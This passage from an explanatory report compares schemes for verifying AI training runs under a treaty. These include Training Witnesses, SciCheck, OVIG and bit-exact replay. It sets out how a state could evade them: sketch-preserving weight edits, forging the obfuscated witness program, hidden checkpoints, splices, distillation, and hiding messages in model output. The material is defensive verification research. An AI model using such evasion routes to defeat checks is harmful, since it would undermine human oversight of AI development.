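and hashes the result. Q is a fixed random matrix with few columns, so R is much smaller than W. If each row of W has 4,096 weights and Q has 41 columns, each row of R has only 41 numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that, in exact arithmetic and for practically any random Q, changing between one and 41 weights in a row always changes R. A cheater who wants to leave R unchanged must alter at least 42 weights in that row, by amounts that cancel out.

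The entries also contain a hash of every short run of consecutive tokens in the batch. A Verifier can use these hashes to search the record for a known passage without seeing the rest of the data. This could help enforce a ban on particular weapons documents, although a paraphrase would not match.

Another rule limits the size of the compiled program that carries out each step, so that a trainer cannot hide data inside it. This limit also partly addresses Baker and colleagues' worry about code that secretly pulls a model towards a chosen target. Steering a model towards billions of chosen weights requires storing them somewhere, and they would not fit in a small program.

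### What the soundness claim covers

If a false step always fails when challenged, a run with k false steps escapes with probability

P(escape) = (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the challenge rate. At p = 0.01, the scheme would catch a run with 300 false steps about 95% of the time and one with 100 about 63% of the time. A single false step would be caught only 1% of the time. In the data-tampering tests described earlier, detection rates almost exactly matched the theory.

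The formal guarantee is much weaker against changes designed to leave the sketch unchanged. If the optimizer's running averages are also correct, a challenge can catch such a change only if the one weight it picks at random is among those altered. When a cheater alters G of the model's n weights, the chance of detection at that step is p · G/n. For 1,000 altered weights out of 2 billion, that is five in a billion.

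Changes like these may be of little use to a cheater. Liu and Sharma tried to alter how a model with 100 million weights responded to chosen sequences while keeping its sketch and its other responses the same. The sketch detected every altered model they report, but this evidence comes from one small model and one kind of attack.

With 1% of steps challenged, training Liu and Sharma's largest model on two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown would add about 17 days to a three-month run, which a state may be reluctant to accept.

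Liu and Sharma built a website that receives the entries during training and checks them using a small, constant amount of memory. They stream the entries because the full record is large, but they say a trainer could store it locally instead. A treaty would therefore have to require live delivery.

### Two assumptions a state could break

Liu and Sharma give the Verifier the complete initial state and assume that inspecting it would reveal anything substantial a trainer had hidden there. They do not require a random start, so that the scheme also works for fine-tuning. The assumption is weakest when a government declares secretly trained weights as an ordinary older model, because inspectors expect such a model to be capable and cannot tell from its weights what it has learned.

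The other assumption is that nobody can forge the work of the program that writes the entries. This program runs on the trainer's computers, chooses the steps to challenge, repeats them and signs the results. The Verifier checks the signatures and hashes but does no training.

The program's code is obfuscated, or made deliberately hard to read or modify. A state that extracted the secrets inside could predict whether the program would challenge a false step, and make trivial changes to the batch until it predicted no challenge. It could also sign entries for steps that never took place.

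Liu and Sharma had an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, attack the program for eight hours, and the agent failed to produce a false record. They did not do a full professional audit and do not claim the program is completely secure. An intelligence agency would have far more time and expertise, and physical control of the computers. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that proves cryptographically that the program ran correctly, but their practical system relies on obfuscation.

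A treaty could avoid trusting this program by having the Verifier issue the challenges. The state would send each entry, wait for the Verifier's random draw, and keep the weights and running averages from the start of each chosen step for replay in the trusted cluster. These take up 10 to 20 terabytes for a very large model, so challenging 1% of 100,000 steps would require 10 to 20 petabytes of storage, which a state could afford. But Training Witnesses repeats a challenged step immediately on the same chips, where the results should match exactly. The trusted cluster might use different chips, so its results might not match exactly.

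### Replay on different chips

Different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation because they round after each addition, which makes the total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Chips split long sums into many parts, and the order in which they add them depends on the chip and the software.

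The tolerance for these differences gives a forger some room, and SciCheck shows how much. Its trainer commits to one hash-tree root per epoch, covering every segment in that epoch, and the Verifier replays ten segments of 50 steps each. This reduced peak storage for one small classifier from 2.3 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, because the trainer could delete segments the Verifier had not drawn. But the trainer can rewrite anything recorded since the last root. A large language model may see most of its data only once, so a treaty would need commitments much more often than once per epoch.

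Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance from errors in the Verifier's honest replays, with a tenfold margin. For their image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, where an error of 1 means the reported weights did not move. At 0.84, a segment could pass after moving the weights only about a sixth as far as honest training would have.

Replay nevertheless caught every run in which the trainer reversed some of the corrections to the weights or used mislabelled data, because these attacks affected every segment. When the trainer fabricated 30% of a run, 2–4% of the forgeries passed, and none passed when it fabricated half. Replay would catch a single altered segment only 1.5–12% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forged records designed to pass replay.

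### Comparing gradients instead of weights

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) look for a measure that is harder to forge. Their scheme is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. It compares gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each weight before the optimizer turns them into an update.

The Verifier replays a segment and obtains its own final weights. Using the same batch, it then calculates the gradient at those weights and at the reported ones, and takes the difference between the two gradients for each weight. To pass, these differences must stay within a limit at each of 23 percentiles. The test uses percentiles because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights. The limits come from honest replays on ten types of GPU and were tripled in the attack tests.

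Su and colleagues tested the scheme on two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion). Some attacks saved work by skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients or calculating with less precision. Another altered the training inputs, and for the language models it changed a single token. The check caught every attack in the segments it replayed.

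They also tested an attacker who knew the check's limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as those limits allowed. Without a check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted answers in Qwen3-4B. With the gradient check, it changed none, even when each segment covered 2,000 steps. A check on the distance between weights, in the style of Proof-of-Learning, also stopped the attack when segments were one step long. But noise builds up over longer replays, so this check needs a wider tolerance, and the attack succeeded 13% of the time with 100-step segments and every time with 2,000-step segments.

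| | Liu and Sharma | Nguyen and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Language models, 100 million to 2 billion weights | Three small networks, up to 500,000 weights | Four language and image models |
| Commitments | Every step | Every epoch | Once, after training |
| Replay compares | Weight sketch, optimizer state and one weight | Weights | Gradients |
| Attacks tested | Added, skipped or substituted data; altered weights | Reversed corrections, wrong labels, fabricated steps | Skipped work, stale or imprecise updates, altered inputs, targeted changes |
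| Detection | Almost certain for enough false data to poison a model | All runs altered throughout; 53–69% of runs with a tenth fabricated | All attacks in replayed segments |

These detection rates are not directly comparable, because the last column leaves out the chance that the Verifier picks the wrong segments. In many of the Qwen tests, training changed only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights, so the results may not apply to a full pretraining run. The scheme also does not cover attacks aimed directly at the optimizer's running averages.

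Some features of the scheme would help a treaty. Neighbouring segments share a single committed checkpoint, and the record must end at the delivered model, which closes a gap in SciCheck. Other features suit a customer better than a rival state. The customer supplies the starting model, and the company commits to its record only after training, by which time a forger could have rewritten it.

The scheme also relies on a commercial deterrent, a deposit that a company loses if it is caught cheating. In Su and colleagues' example, the deposit would be about $493 if the Verifier replayed 5% of the segments. The deposit has to exceed the cheater's expected gain, and no realistic sum would do that for a state that wants a dangerous model. Replaying 5% of 2,000-step segments, with a committee of five checking each one, added 14.3% to the computing cost.

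### Removing the noise

A more complete solution is to make the replay match the original run bit for bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, MIRI, 2026) shows that much of the apparent randomness in running a model is predictable. The paper assumes a covert adversary who exploits any discrepancy a Verifier has to excuse as noise. Such an adversary might hide messages in a model's output, or run extra work on a monitored server and blame the altered results on rounding.

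Cankaya ran models repeatedly with the same type of chip, the same software and the same batch size, and the results matched exactly, even on different physical chips at two cloud companies. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers to a shared total in whatever order they arrived.

To reproduce a result, the Verifier needs to know

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights;
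- how the work was divided among chips;
- the software versions, including any custom code;
- the batch size at each pass through the model.

The first four usually stay fixed while a model is in use, so the state mainly has to record one extra number per pass.

The Verifier can replay training on different chips. Cankaya built a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs. For one part of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. Such replays are slow, but random sampling makes them practical. If 0.1% of records are false, checking 3,200 has about a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are.

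Exact matching also limits what a state can hide in the margin of error. Adding an undeclared request to a batch often changes the rounding in the declared requests' results. A Verifier that knows the exact expected results can spot the change, although some changes in batch size leave the results unchanged.

The main weakness for treaty verification is that these experiments cover only inference. Training also has to calculate gradients and combine them across many chips, and some common software for this adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that developers of the most advanced models already prefer predictable alternatives, but does not test exact replay of training.

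Training can be replayed exactly, but this takes extra computing and storage. Su and colleagues compare their scheme with an earlier method that records how the original chips rounded their results, so that another chip can round the same way. They report that the earlier method adds 4.75 times as much computing overhead as theirs and needs about 1,149 times as much storage. A treaty could instead require deterministic software and replay on the same type of chip.

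The alternative is to tolerate noise but use more precise arithmetic. *Trusting What You Cannot See* found in tests of inference that a common 16-bit number format produced errors large enough for attackers to exploit, while a 32-bit format made them 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

### The three strategies against a full chain

The table shows how the three strategies would fare against the strongest record these proposals could provide, assuming the state makes no other mistakes. In this scenario, the state sends an entry after every training step, the Verifier then selects each step for replay with a 1% chance, and replay is exact. Nobody has demonstrated all of this for a large training run.

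| Strategy | Chance of passing the chain and replay | Check that could still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden starting checkpoint | 100% | Seed check on the starting weights |
| Splice with one false step | 99% | Distance test on every segment |
| Distillation from a secret model | 100% | Tracing the training text, or finding the teacher's compute |

If a state starts its declared run from a hidden checkpoint, the first entry is a correct hash of the secret weights, and every later entry describes real training. The chain prevents anyone from changing this record but does not reveal what happened before it began. The fine-tuning schemes avoid the problem by assuming a trusted start. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the company publishes the hash of its base model in advance, and the customer trusts that hash. Inspectors enforcing a treaty cannot trust the starting model when the inspected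 state supplies it.

If a run must start from random weights, the seed check blocks this strategy, provided the Verifier always replays the opening steps. Otherwise, a state could swap in its secret weights during those steps. Swapping them in later would be a splice. If a run starts from inherited weights, those weights need an earlier training record that passes the same checks.

A splice passes the chain check because the entry at the join contains the correct hash of the previous entry, even though the training step that the joining entry records never happened. Exact replay would expose that step if the Verifier sampled it, but does not make the Verifier more likely to sample it.

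Exact replay does rule out a more gradual splice. If replay allowed a loose tolerance, a state could shift the weights slightly towards its secret model at every step and pass each check. Exact replay allows no tolerance, so any of those steps would fail if replayed. Spreading the shift over 300 steps would give the Verifier about a 95% chance of catching it, so the state does better to make the whole change at once.

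An abrupt switch between separate runs makes the weights jump, and Choi and colleagues' distance test can find the jump without relying on a random sample to include it. The Verifier needs the checkpoints themselves for this test, because their hashes don't show how far apart they are. A full chain with exact replay and a distance test on every segment should therefore expose most splices between separately trained models.

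A state might have more success if its secret training branched off from the declared run, because the weights would probably jump less. Such a branch could be enough to add a small amount of forbidden data. If the state used its declared chips, the live chain would also show a gap. A 90-day run of 100,000 steps produces an entry about every 78 seconds, so a day of secret training would leave a gap of about 1,100 entries. The state could blame a crash, but the Verifier could replay the steps around every interruption. Using other chips would avoid the gap, but those chips would have to escape compute accounting.

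Distillation passes too. The chain shows when the state committed to the training text, not who wrote it.

Exact replay of inference would make it easier to check whether a declared model wrote that text, because the state could no longer blame rounding when the regenerated words differ. The state could still claim that humans wrote its secret teacher model's output, which replay cannot test.
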